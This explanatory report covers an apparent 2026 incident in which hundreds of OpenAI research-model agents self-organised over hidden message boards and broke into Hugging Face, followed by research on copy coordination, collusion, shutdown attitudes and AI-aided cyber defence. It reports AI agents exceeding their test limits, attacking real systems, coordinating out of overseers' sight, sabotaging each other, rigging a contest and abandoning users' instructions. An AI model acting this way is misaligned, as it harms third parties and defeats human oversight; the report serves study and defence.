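| Agents reach the internet again after OpenAI restarts the tests | July 7, about 21:00 | July 8, 00:06 | About 3 hours |
| OpenAI tells JFrog about the first flaw | July 5 | July 6 | 1 day |
| Hugging Face shuts the agents out | July 11 | July 13 | About 2.5 days |
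| OpenAI links its agents to the attack after Hugging Face shuts them out | July 13 | July 20 | 7 days |
| OpenAI's first sighting of the board leads to a warning to Hugging Face | Around May 26 | July 20 | About 8 weeks |

The agents shared what they found much faster than the defenders did, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. The defenders first had to discover that something was wrong, while a finding was obvious to the agent that made it. Hugging Face also had to keep its service running and work out whether customers' data was affected. The agents also saved time by skipping checks that would have prevented some of their mistakes.

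Willing defenders could still act quickly once they understood a problem. OpenAI, for example, told JFrog about the flaw within a day or so. The longest delay came from failing to see what the board meant. OpenAI could probably have prevented the attack on its own by stopping the tests in June, or by not restarting them on July 7.

The agents took less than 13 hours to go from their first command on one Hugging Face server to administrator control of several groups of servers. Attackers who could repeat that every 13 hours would have had time to do the same to five more companies in the three days between when Hugging Face locked the agents out and when it publicly disclosed the attack. But repeating it elsewhere might take longer, because the agents relied on flaws in Hugging Face's systems and had prepared for days.

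The defenders were also lucky. Most of the agents had already stopped for some other reason when Hugging Face locked out the rest.

### How the public account changed

At first, the public heard about a single unknown attacker. On July 20, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the break-in as apparently one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. The next day, OpenAI identified itself as the source of the attack.

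On July 27, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gave a detailed timeline. A passage that skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* still attributes the attack to "an autonomous AI agent" that used several OpenAI models. The 700 agents apparently looked like a single agent to Hugging Face.

In early August, OpenAI gave a talk at Black Hat, a security conference. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, used it to trace the message boards back to May. By the time of the July attack, agents had been leaving each other messages for two months.

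The two reports of August 26 added the number of agents and the missed alerts. OpenAI admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". By then, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI, and Anthropic and Meta had said that their own models had also broken into real systems during testing (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*). Europe's reporting rules may not cover the research model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*).

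An account of how the agents had organised themselves appeared almost six weeks after Hugging Face's first disclosure. A two-line warning about message boards could have helped other AI companies running similar tests much sooner.

### The limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The questions didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI responded, or the later break-in at OpenAI itself. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, although they say it removed nothing important without telling readers.

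The investigators took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They stand by their conclusions but acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that their wish not to discourage future investigations affected some of their wording.

They first worked with about 285 transcripts, which turned out to hold only around 30 percent of the relevant activity. On their last visit, OpenAI gave them a much fuller set, bringing the total to about 1,300. They could then trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that had produced them, so they are unlikely to have missed a large part of the activity on the main board.

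A bigger concern is that copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, did most of the analysis because the transcripts were so long. The model made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators worry that it made the agents seem more impressive and better coordinated than they were. The number of messages is fairly reliable because it comes from simple text searches. The estimate that PHASEONE[big] sent 10 percent of assignments is rougher, and the accounts of what individual agents intended deserve the most caution.

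### Had OpenAI trained them to do this?

In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Newport argues that commentators have made the episode sound much stranger than it was. He stresses that an agent is only a model run in a loop. The model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer and may imitate science fiction about AI.

Newport first suggested that the "swarm" was an ordinary case of one agent splitting its work among helpers. On September 1, after reading the METR report more closely, he added that OpenAI had actually run many hundreds of independent agents. He also relayed other commentators' point that the model was tuned to cooperate, so communication between the agents was "somewhat expected".

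OpenAI's report supports that point. It says OpenAI trained the research model for "persistence and multiagent collaboration". OpenAI normally gives its models an official tool for working together, and it believes the models kept working together in situations where they didn't have the tool. In rare cases, training then rewarded them for using improvised channels. In one of the training runs behind the research model, the rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but the more serious kinds rose sharply.

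The attack is therefore poor evidence that copies of any AI model would cooperate like this. Copies of a model trained to work alone might have ignored the board, or used it only to ask for help. The research model also had some practice, because earlier message boards existed during its training.

But training to collaborate doesn't fully explain what happened. A reader who replied to Newport pointed out that delegating to helpers is different from hundreds of agents with separate tasks organising themselves without a manager. OpenAI's official tool lets an agent start a small number of helpers, whereas here about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had tried to keep apart developed leaders, vetoes and signatures in five days. Newport's doubts about written reasoning apply more to the agents' motives than to their actions, because the messages and the break-in are on record.

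The objection also doesn't make the episode less worrying for defenders, because companies want agents that persist and work well in teams, and they will probably keep training for both.

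## Do copies of one AI act under one command?

Nearly all the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of the same model, yet they had to invent leaders, vetoes and signatures to work together. Years earlier, researchers who wrote about copied minds had expected copies to need much less organisation.

### Why copies might act as one

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, argues that software could be copied without creating competing interests. A company can't clone its best employee, and a clone would want its own salary and promotion. People leave work to others because evolution gave them interests of their own, but a digital mind might have none. Copies without self-interest could share one set of goals and cooperate without needing rules or punishments.

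If ten copies of one AI ran the ten firms in the earlier example and cared only about the firms' combined losses, the first victim would warn the others at once. Sotala also expects copies to pass on skills as files and to misunderstand one another less than people do, because they use the same concepts.

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) uses the term "copy clan" for a group of nearly identical programs with a common goal. He suggests that a billion copies could synchronise their databases regularly, so that each knew everything any of them had learned in the past hour.

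Copies might still diverge as their experiences differ. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposes a way to limit this among emulations, which are software models of human brains. An organisation could test one emulation thoroughly, save it and run as many copies as it needed. It would delete each copy after a short time and start a fresh one from the saved version. The copies would have to accept deletion, as a soldier may accept death for a country. Shulman thinks a copy might do so if it believed that what mattered about it would survive in the others.

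Sotala says that many of these advantages depend on how easy digital minds are to understand and modify. Bostrom points out that such a group needs a common goal rather than a common origin, so whoever builds it must know how to give many agents the same final goal. Developers can't yet reliably choose a model's goals, although they can copy the model exactly.

### Goals that refer to "me"

Copies of an AI can conflict even when they have the same wish, like identical twins who each want to win the same race. They have no conflict if they want the same outcome, as when both twins want their school to win. An agent is usually instructed to finish its own task, and two copies with different tasks may get in each other's way.

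Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment designed to put copies of one model in conflict. Anthropic told three copies to rewrite the same program on a shared server, each in a different programming language. At first, none had any information about the others. Anthropic watched each group for four hours and ran the experiment 120 times with each of several models.

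Copies of every model soon assumed that the other copies were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage one another. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that kept shutting down each other's programs. Most groups of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, two older models, either ended the fight by force or never settled it. In other runs, all but one of the copies gave up. But 98 percent of the groups of Mythos 5, a more capable model, reached a truce, sometimes after one copy locked the others out and then let them back in.

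Anthropic built the conflict into the tasks, so the experiment doesn't measure how often copies' goals will clash. It does show that copies with the same weights, the numbers that training produces, can still fight. But defenders shouldn't count on such fights, because copies of Mythos 5 often made peace. In several runs, they held a contest to see which language produced the fastest program. The copy using Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers then conceded, which meant abandoning their users' instructions.

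Agents that each have a goal about themselves don't always conflict. For example, any of the Hugging Face agents could pass its own test without making another fail.

How a copy treats other copies may also depend on what the model takes "I" to mean. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained versions of five openly available models to identify with their weights, the running copy, their model family, their goal or their preferences. They trained each version on 1,200 short dialogues that described what "I" referred to and contained no wishes or plans.

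Before this training, the models regarded an identical copy as themselves in fewer than 1 percent of their answers. Afterwards, the figure was 70 percent for versions that identified with their weights and 80 percent for those that identified with their goal, but zero for those that identified with the running copy. Hao and Ho also asked whether the models would agree to be shut down if an identical copy took over their work. The untrained models agreed 47 percent of the time, while those that identified with their goal agreed 95 percent of the time.

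The untrained models did not favor their copies. They accepted an unrelated AI as a replacement 58 percent of the time, slightly more often than a copy. So the willingness to be deleted that Shulman's scheme needs doesn't seem to arise without training, but a small amount of training can produce much of it. The models were answering questions about imaginary situations and might behave differently in real ones.

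The results also suggest that copies could easily stop seeing each other as the same individual. The versions that identified with their weights had learned that any change to the weights creates a different individual. If two companies retrained such a model for different jobs, the copies might no longer identify with each other, and the retraining might change their goals too.

### What each copy knows

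A new copy starts with all the knowledge stored in the saved model, but from then on it gets new information only through its own context. Today's agents mostly share what they learn by writing it down for others to read. If a million copies each wrote a 100-word summary every hour, each copy would have 100 million words to read per hour. Some copies would have to filter the summaries for the rest, and they might leave out something important.

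Anthropic tested whether groups of four agents could combine what they knew. The agents discussed two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted for one. The facts they all had favoured the wrong option, while facts known to just one agent each showed which was right. Over 400 trials per model, groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while the other models' groups did so 17 to 36 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected from chance.

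A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the agents could reason well enough. In a group, they either didn't mention facts that only they knew or didn't press them once the others seemed to agree. The CIA and FBI officials who met in New York in June 2001 failed in much the same way, when the analyst who knew about Mihdhar's visa said nothing. Agents from the same model still had this problem, although those from the better model had it much less.

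Trusting a lone member more would help with this problem, but it would make a group easier to deceive. In another experiment, an agent made a series of decisions using reports from four scripted sources, and nobody warned it that one of them sometimes lied. When that source lied often, Mythos 5 was still right about 85 percent of the time, while Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to about 62 percent. Defenders who could forge messages between copies might therefore mislead some models much more easily than others.

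Signatures make forgery harder, but if copies start with the same secret key, defenders who captured one copy could send signed messages in the name of any other. They would also learn every plan and password the copies started with.

Copies that have to hide can't talk as freely as the Hugging Face agents did. If defenders had a 1 in 10,000 chance of noticing any given message, they would almost certainly discover a group that exchanged 70,000 messages, roughly the Hugging Face total. They would have about a 10 percent chance of discovering a group that exchanged only 1,000, but the copies in that group would know much less about what the others were doing. Noticing the messages isn't enough if nobody acts on them, as happened with OpenAI's staff that summer.

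### Working together or separately

Some work needs very little communication. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instructions to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents shared a forum, reviewed one another's findings and could search wherever they liked. For comparison, Anthropic ran separate agents, each assigned a part of the code.

With the model Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws and the separate agents found 21. The group used 27 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), while the separate agents used 6.5 million. The group therefore found about ten flaws per million tokens, compared with about three for the separate agents.

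Even this comparison overstates the group's advantage, because about half of the flaws it found were outside the core directories where Anthropic had told the separate agents to look. Within those directories, the two methods did about equally well per token. The group's freedom to search elsewhere may explain most of its advantage. To measure the value of coordination, Anthropic could let 45 agents without a forum search all the code.

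Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so an attacker might want to use both. The agents in the group also built tools and began to specialise, and Anthropic expects this kind of coordination to be the better method in the future. Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation thinks coordination already matters more in real attacks than in this test. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026) that many agents can do more before the defenders respond, and that one agent can tell another what kind of flaw to look for.

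Agents find it much harder to cooperate when their work depends on what others are doing. Anthropic asked groups of up to 80 agents to build a fantasy game in 12 hours. The 80 copies of Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes to the shared code but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Copies of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by staying out of each other's files. Only the copies of Sonnet 5 regularly worked on the same files and still got most of their changes accepted.

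In some of these runs, Anthropic named one agent chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. This made little difference, and all the games were bad. A good chief executive might help more on a task the agents are better at. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that copies will work well together once one of them is in command.

### When thinking alike helps

Copies that reason alike have an advantage when they all need to do the same thing. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents sold the same product, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

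The same similarity causes trouble when copies need to do different things. In one test, agents sharing a computer system all kept repeating their requests to get their jobs through. They sent 2.4 million requests in one run, and the system accepted 117. In another test, 18 of 30 agents that started together gave their separate versions of a program the same name. The Hugging Face agents' complaints about duplicated work may have had a similar cause.

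Thinking alike doesn't guarantee cooperation either. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each player gains by betraying the others, but all of them lose if everyone does it. Identical players might cooperate, since each can predict that the others will choose as it does. But when Anthropic's agents played the game repeatedly and could talk to each other, they all chose the same strategy, which led them to betray one another at the same moment.

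A developer could avoid many of these collisions by numbering the copies and giving each one a different job. That works for problems the developer foresees, but the copies have to communicate to handle the rest. They also have the same weaknesses, so a trick that stops one will probably stop many others.

### Drexler's case against assuming collusion

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler rejected a common assumption in arguments about AI risk, that advanced AI systems would side with one another against people. He asked whether people could safely use AI systems they didn't trust, for example by having some of them check the answers of others.

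In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which adapts part of the 2019 report, Drexler writes that collusion is easier when only a few systems need to take part and the plot can survive a few defectors. It is also easier when the systems are alike, can communicate freely and can watch each other's behaviour over many decisions. Designers can make collusion harder by using many systems with different training, rewarding some for finding mistakes in the others' work, and limiting what passes between them. Drexler argues that these are sensible ways to get reliable answers anyway, so safety wouldn't require an unusual sacrifice.

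Copies of one model that share a message board meet most of his conditions for easy collusion. His argument is therefore a reason not to use copies to check one another, rather than a reason to expect them to stay divided.

He also counts a large number of members as an obstacle to collusion, but this depends on the members deciding independently. If each of 1,000 agents has a separate 1 percent chance of reporting a plot, at least one almost certainly will. If they all make the same decision, the chance that anyone reports it stays at 1 percent. About 1,200 agents used the message board in July, and the investigators found none that tried to alert a human.

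Critics reply that if several systems much cleverer than their designers could all gain by cooperating, they would probably find a way to do so that the designers hadn't thought of. They might not need to exchange messages if each could predict what the others would do. The sellers in the pricing experiment cooperated without direct messages, but they came from the same developer and could see each other's prices, so the experiment doesn't test the arrangement Drexler recommends.

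Neither side can settle the question for systems far more capable than today's. Researchers could at least test whether mixed groups of models from different companies collude less than copies of one model do. Meanwhile, commercial pressure may work against Drexler's approach, since Anderson expects developers to train agents for increasingly complex teamwork. Anderson also reports a case outside OpenAI, in which Britain's AI Security Institute found copies of Mythos 5 using public code repositories to coordinate between test runs.

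### Misbehaving together without a plan

Copies can also do harm at the same time without agreeing on anything. Anderson describes two ways this could happen. Bad behaviour can spread from one agent to another, as when an OpenAI agent justified continuing the attack with the words "peers doing it". Or something that many copies come across, such as a file in a company's shared code, may make each of them misbehave.

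Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of misbehaving on any given day. If the copies fail independently, about one misbehaves each day, and staff can get used to dealing with it. If they all respond to the same trigger, years may pass without a problem before all 1,000 misbehave at once. The daily average is the same in both cases, but staff who can handle one or two misbehaving copies may not be able to handle 1,000.

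So a model doesn't need a secret long-term goal to be dangerous in large numbers. Anderson thinks developers underestimate the risk, though he considers such failures less dangerous than a deliberate conspiracy. Copies with no plan can't divide up the work or wait for the best moment. Shutting down a leader wouldn't help defenders, but removing the trigger might stop every copy at once.

The evidence on how easily bad behaviour spreads between agents is mixed. Anderson cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that the spread of harmful ideas between agents is easy to prevent for now. Another study, by Weckbecker and colleagues, examined a subtler kind of spread that would be harder to filter out. The Hugging Face attack may make bad behaviour seem to spread more easily than it does, because agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking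 for ways to cheat.

A group can also behave worse than its members would alone. Anderson reports that Shen and colleagues found that organisations of AI agents often acted less ethically than the same model working as a single agent. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showed that a group of agents may not accept human correction even if each agent would accept it alone. Testing one copy is therefore not enough to predict how many copies will behave together.

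### What copying provides

Unity of purpose is the easiest of the three kinds for copies to achieve. If the original model wants a particular change in the world, its copies will want the same change, at least until retraining or different experiences give them different goals. Copies whose goals refer to themselves or their own tasks may have to bargain instead, though copies of Mythos 5 usually did so within four hours.

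Copies of one AI automatically share the same information only at the moment of copying. After that, they have to build channels, decide what to read and work out whom to believe. They can do this much faster than firms that have to consult their lawyers, but they may still come to share false beliefs, as the Hugging Face agents did.

Copying an AI doesn't by itself put the copies under one command. Every copy has an equal claim to lead, so the group needs a rule for choosing a leader and a reason to obey it. The copies could agree in advance that the one with the lowest number is in charge. But if defenders cut the network in two, the half without the leader would have to wait or choose another, which might leave the group with two commanders.

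Shulman's remedy for drifting values, replacing old copies with fresh ones, makes the other kinds of unity harder to keep. The copies that have run longest are the natural leaders because they know the most about the current situation, but they have also had the most time to change. Replacing them restores the original goals but loses any knowledge they hadn't written down.

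## Using AI to lower the cost of sharing and joint action

Defenders, too, can run many copies of AI models and give them much of the reading, translating and checking that delays a warning. How much this helps depends on how much of the delay comes from such work rather than from people who can't or won't decide.

### Reading and translating reports

Many firms notice an intruder only because somebody else has described one. The description may be a blog post, a PDF or an email, and an analyst has to pick out the indicators and copy them into the firm's security software. A language model can do this in seconds and write the result in STIX, a standard format for sharing threat information.

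The hard part is understanding what each detail means. For example, a report might include the fact that a malicious program first contacted Google to check that it was online. Software that collected every address in the report would put Google on the block list.

In *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025), Emanuele Mezzi, Fabio Massacci and Katja Tuma tested three leading models on 350 threat reports. The models didn't perform well enough on reports of realistic length, gave inconsistent answers and were overconfident. Showing them examples or training them further helped only partly. Newer models presumably do better, but a firm may find it hard to tell by how much. GAO found in November 2026 that there are still no widely accepted criteria for judging generative AI's abilities in cyber attack or defence.

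### Removing names and secrets

A firm that has noticed an intruder may be unwilling to share its report because the report identifies a customer or an employee. The government's sharing service scans for personal data, but a language model can also rewrite whole sentences, changing "the clerk in our Leeds office who handles refunds" to "an employee".

The remaining text may still identify the victim. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer personal details such as location and income from people's Reddit comments, with up to 85 percent accuracy. They later used this ability to anonymize text. One model guesses who wrote the text, another rewrites it to remove the clues, and the two steps are repeated several times.

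Even a very good tool would make mistakes. If it left an identifying detail in one report out of 100, a hub that released 1,000 reports would expose about ten victims. An intelligence agency that could lose an informant will probably want a person to read every report before it is released. GAO writes that the cybersecurity agency planned to make it easier to release the unclassified parts of classified indicators. AI could mark those parts quickly, but originator control would still apply.

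### Comparing lists without showing them

Suppose firms A and B each keep a list of suspicious internet addresses and want to know which ones they have in common, without revealing the rest. Exchanging hashes (digital fingerprints) of IPv4 addresses would not keep the rest secret, because there are only about 4.3 billion possible addresses, and a computer can hash them all and match the results to the hashes on each list.

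*Private set intersection* avoids this problem. Each firm scrambles its list with a secret key, and then the other firm scrambles the result with its own key. The order doesn't matter, so an address on both lists ends up as the same number.

In this tiny example, each address is a small number. A's secret is to square a number and B's is to cube it, and both keep only the remainder after dividing by 23.

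| Address | Held by | After its owner's key | After both keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | 4 | 18 |
| 8 | A | 18 | 13 |
| 8 | B | 6 | 13 |
| 12 | B | 3 | 9 |

The number 13 appears for both firms, so they have one address in common. If B returns A's numbers in their original order, A can see that the match is address 8. Anyone could undo this scrambling by trying a few powers, but real systems use numbers too large for that to be practical.

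A match gives both firms independent confirmation that an address is suspicious. But comparing lists of suspicious addresses can't warn a firm about an intruder it has never suspected. To get such a warning, the firm would have to enter every address that had contacted its network that week. If one matched the other firm's list of known intruders, the first firm would learn about a break-in it had missed.

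The method doesn't check whether members submit honest lists. An adversary who joined as a member could enter its own addresses to see whether the defenders had noticed them.

*Federated learning* lets firms train a shared detector without pooling their records. Each firm trains a copy on its own data and sends only the resulting settings to a hub, which averages them and sends the average back for another round. Suppose two banks are training a fraud detector, and one setting controls how suspicious a transfer at 3 a.m. looks. Bank A has 100 records and gets a value of 0.2, while Bank B has 300 records and gets 0.6. The average, weighted by number of records, is (100 × 0.2 + 300 × 0.6) / 400, or 0.5.

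The banks can hide even these settings from the hub. If they secretly agree on the number 7, A can send 20 + 7 and B can send 180 − 7. The hub still gets the right total of 200 but can't tell what either bank contributed. This also makes it harder to catch a member who sends false settings to corrupt the detector.

In 2025 Swift, the network banks use to send one another payment instructions, reported an experiment with 13 banks. A model trained across the banks' data was twice as good at spotting known frauds as one trained on a single bank's data. The transactions were artificial, so the gain could be larger or smaller with real customers.

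### Writing fixes

AI can also help defenders act on what they know. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to see whether AI systems could find and fix flaws without human help. In the final, the teams' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied fixes for 11.

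The contest had its own system for testing fixes. Outside the contest, the maintainers of an open-source program, who are often volunteers, must check each report, accept a fix and release it. Users then have to install the new version.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. The company considered the model too dangerous to release publicly because attackers could use it to find and exploit flaws. Most of the organisations build or maintain software that many others rely on. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, adding fields such as power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

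Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May 22 the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Before Anthropic tells maintainers about a flaw, one of six outside security firms usually reproduces it, judges how serious it is and checks whether a fix already exists. Anthropic sends unchecked reports directly to maintainers who ask for them. In *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, it promises to label reports that began with AI, include a suggested fix where possible, and agree on a pace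 before sending many reports to one project.

The table shows the progress of these open-source findings. It doesn't include flaws that partners found in their own code. The May counts of reports and patches come from Anthropic's dashboard as quoted by Openwall (2026), and the November figures from a later version of the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
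| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers patched 532 flaws in those 164 days, or about 23 a week. At that rate they would need almost four years to patch the other 4,458 that Anthropic had reported. The true backlog may be smaller, since some reports are wrong and Anthropic may miss some patches.

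Findings also pile up before they reach maintainers. By November, the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009, but Anthropic had passed only 1,862 of the reviewed findings on to maintainers. At least 28,000 more had been neither reviewed nor sent. So the bottleneck moved from finding flaws to checking, reporting and fixing them. The backlog is also a risk, because anyone who stole Anthropic's list would get thousands of working ways into other people's software.

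Patching goes much faster when a company can fix its own code. Anthropic says customers of its Claude Security product used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, while open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The flaws may have differed in difficulty, and companies have paid staff, but Anthropic points out that these companies also didn't have to go through volunteers and a disclosure process.

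### The dispute over Glasswing's results

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has questioned how useful the findings are. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he compared severity ratings for flaws that both Anthropic's model and the maintainers had judged. The model rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, compared with only 51.3 percent for the maintainers.

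In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 fixes in Anthropic's detailed public ledger, just 15 more than in September. Patching continued, though, and Anthropic's dashboard count rose from 421 to 629 over the same two months. Garrity couldn't reconcile the dashboard with the ledger in September, and the gap has since grown. The security expert Bruce Schneier also finds the data odd and criticises Anthropic for withholding details (Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*).

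Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret. For many of them, it publishes a fingerprint of the details so that outsiders can later check that the details haven't been changed. But outsiders can't tell from the fingerprint whether a finding is important.

VulnCheck also found more than 1,600 duplicates in the ledger. The duplicates are bad for Glasswing's record, but as with PHP2Shell, they also suggest that attackers could find the same flaws. Anthropic has drawn a similar conclusion, and from January 2027 it will normally give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before publishing a serious flaw (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). The shorter deadline may make maintainers hurry, but it doesn't give them more time to write fixes.

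### Costs that remain

Suppose the payments company's warning takes 60 hours to protect its rivals: 50 for lawyers and executives to decide what to share, six to prepare and send the report, and four for the rivals to act on it. If AI cuts the last two steps by 90 percent, the total falls only to 51 hours. An intruder who attacks a new firm every six hours would reach nine firms in that time instead of 11. If the company had already decided what to share and needed only an hour to confirm, the total with AI would be two hours, and the intruder would reach only the first firm.

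AI can help a company's lawyers find the relevant rules and draft advice, but customers can still sue the company. When CISA 2015 lapsed, Heather Hogsett of the Bank Policy Institute expected some industries to share less, according to American Banker's *US cybersecurity progress is 'slipping,' report warns*. Better software wouldn't have restored the law's protection. Experts who advised GAO named fragmented regulation and insufficient data sharing among the main challenges for defenders who use AI. An AI system can fill in each regulator's form, but replacing those forms with a single one would require the regulators to agree.

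Free riding and rivalry also remain, however easy AI makes it to share a warning. Private matching can reduce the damage from distrust because a firm reveals less to its partners, but those partners could still misuse what they learn.

Somebody must also have the authority to act. One of the 16 policy options in GAO's assessment would require a person's approval for consequential actions that AI initiates. This adds delay, but wrongly shutting down a payment system could do more harm than the intruder. A firm could let AI block an address for an hour without approval, and require approval for any action that can't easily be undone.

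### Could AI delegates negotiate the agreements?

AI delegates could negotiate sharing agreements between every pair of firms in an industry at once. Each firm would tell its delegate what it was willing to share, with whom, and what it wanted in return.

AI agents can negotiate in large numbers. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then held more than 180,000 negotiations. Agents with a warm manner tended to do better. Some agents used *prompt injection*, hiding instructions in a message to manipulate the AI that reads it, and an adversary could try the same on a defender's agent. The negotiations were simulated, so they show little about whether real companies would honour such deals.

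A delegate may also be too eager to agree. In Anthropic's experiment with three copies of a model rewriting the same program, some copies resolved their conflict by abandoning their users' instructions. A company's delegate that did the same might commit the company to revealing a customer's data.

Information is also hard to sell, because a buyer can't judge a warning without seeing it and has little reason to pay afterwards. Nasim Rahaman and colleagues (2024) proposed using AI buyers that can inspect information and then forget whatever they don't buy. The seller would need some proof that the AI had forgotten it, which might come from running the AI on a computer that neither side controlled.

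Delegates would probably be most useful before an attack, when every firm still has a reason to accept a binding rule and managers and lawyers have time to approve the terms. Once an attack has begun, the first victim's delegate has the same reason as the victim to keep quiet. Fast bargaining also doesn't help much if each agreement then has to wait for a signature.

### The adversary has the same tools

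GAO describes an attacker with little skill who used several commercial AI services in February 2026 to break into devices protected by weak passwords. If AI also let the intruder in the earlier example attack a new firm every hour instead of every six hours, 52 firms would be hit before the 51-hour warning came. The defenders would be much worse off than before either side had AI.

Giovanni Vigna, a computer scientist who co-wrote a National Academies publication on the subject, thinks AI could shift the advantage to defenders if they invest and work together. Defenders can search their own code for flaws before they release it, and fixing a flaw can stop every attacker who relied on it.

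But those advantages depend on fixing flaws as well as finding them. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, the defenders find 80 of them, and an attacker then finds ten of the 100 at random. If the defenders have fixed all 80, about two of the attacker's ten still work. If they have fixed only 12 percent of the 80, the share in Glasswing's November figures, about nine still work.

Defenders gain some time when they get a model first, but perhaps not much. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to 12 months. By August, researchers had found the PHP2Shell flaw with a model that OpenAI also offers to the public.

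### More reports than anyone can handle

AI could produce more reports than maintainers can handle, even if most of the reports are correct. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that AI reports have gone from mostly worthless to high-quality. But several maintainers told Anthropic they were already overloaded, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

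The new service, OSS Scanner, sends reports without a human check, but only to projects that ask for them. Curl's maintainers had stopped paying for reports because so many were junk, and the project's results with OSS Scanner suggest that checking reports is still a lot of work. VulnCheck found that, of 34 published reports, curl had decided 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and not yet assessed the other nine. Curl is only one project, and experts had already examined its code many times, so these results are not enough to judge the service by.

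The best reply to this objection is to give maintainers more help with each report. A report that comes with a test and a suggested fix takes less work to handle, and AI can combine duplicates before anyone reads them. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic has also offered $35 million in credits for its models to organisations that help secure open-source software. According to TNW (2026), the grants will support patching, automation and designs that prevent whole classes of attack. Maintainers will still have to decide whether to trust any fixes that AI writes with these credits.

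### When many defenders use one model

If ten firms use independent tools that each miss 10 percent of attacks, the chance that all ten miss a given attack is one in ten billion. If they all use the same model in the same way, the chance could be 10 percent. An adversary could also buy access to the model and test attacks on it until it found one the model missed.

Buying AI models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. In one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The more accurate models tended to make similar mistakes even when they came from different developers.

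Many defenders can also lose a shared tool at the same time. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. When Anthropic had to withdraw two models in June 2026, any firm whose defences depended on them lost access for 18 days. A shared safeguard can cause the same problem, as Hugging Face found when commercial models refused to analyse the attack on the company.

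Common technical standards create another dependence. Matthews (2026) reports in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that researchers at Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI assistants to other systems. Many of the flaws still had no fix. But different companies wrote this software, so the findings don't show that one attack would work on all of it.

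Defenders could keep a second model from another developer, preferably one they can run on their own computers, as Hugging Face did with a Chinese model. Another of GAO's options is a fallback that doesn't use generative AI, such as fixed rules or manual procedures for critical tasks. Staff would have to practise with it, because a firm that has relied on AI for years may no longer have people who can do the work by hand. One advantage of relying on a single model is that its developer can correct a weakness for every customer at once, but someone has to report the weakness first.
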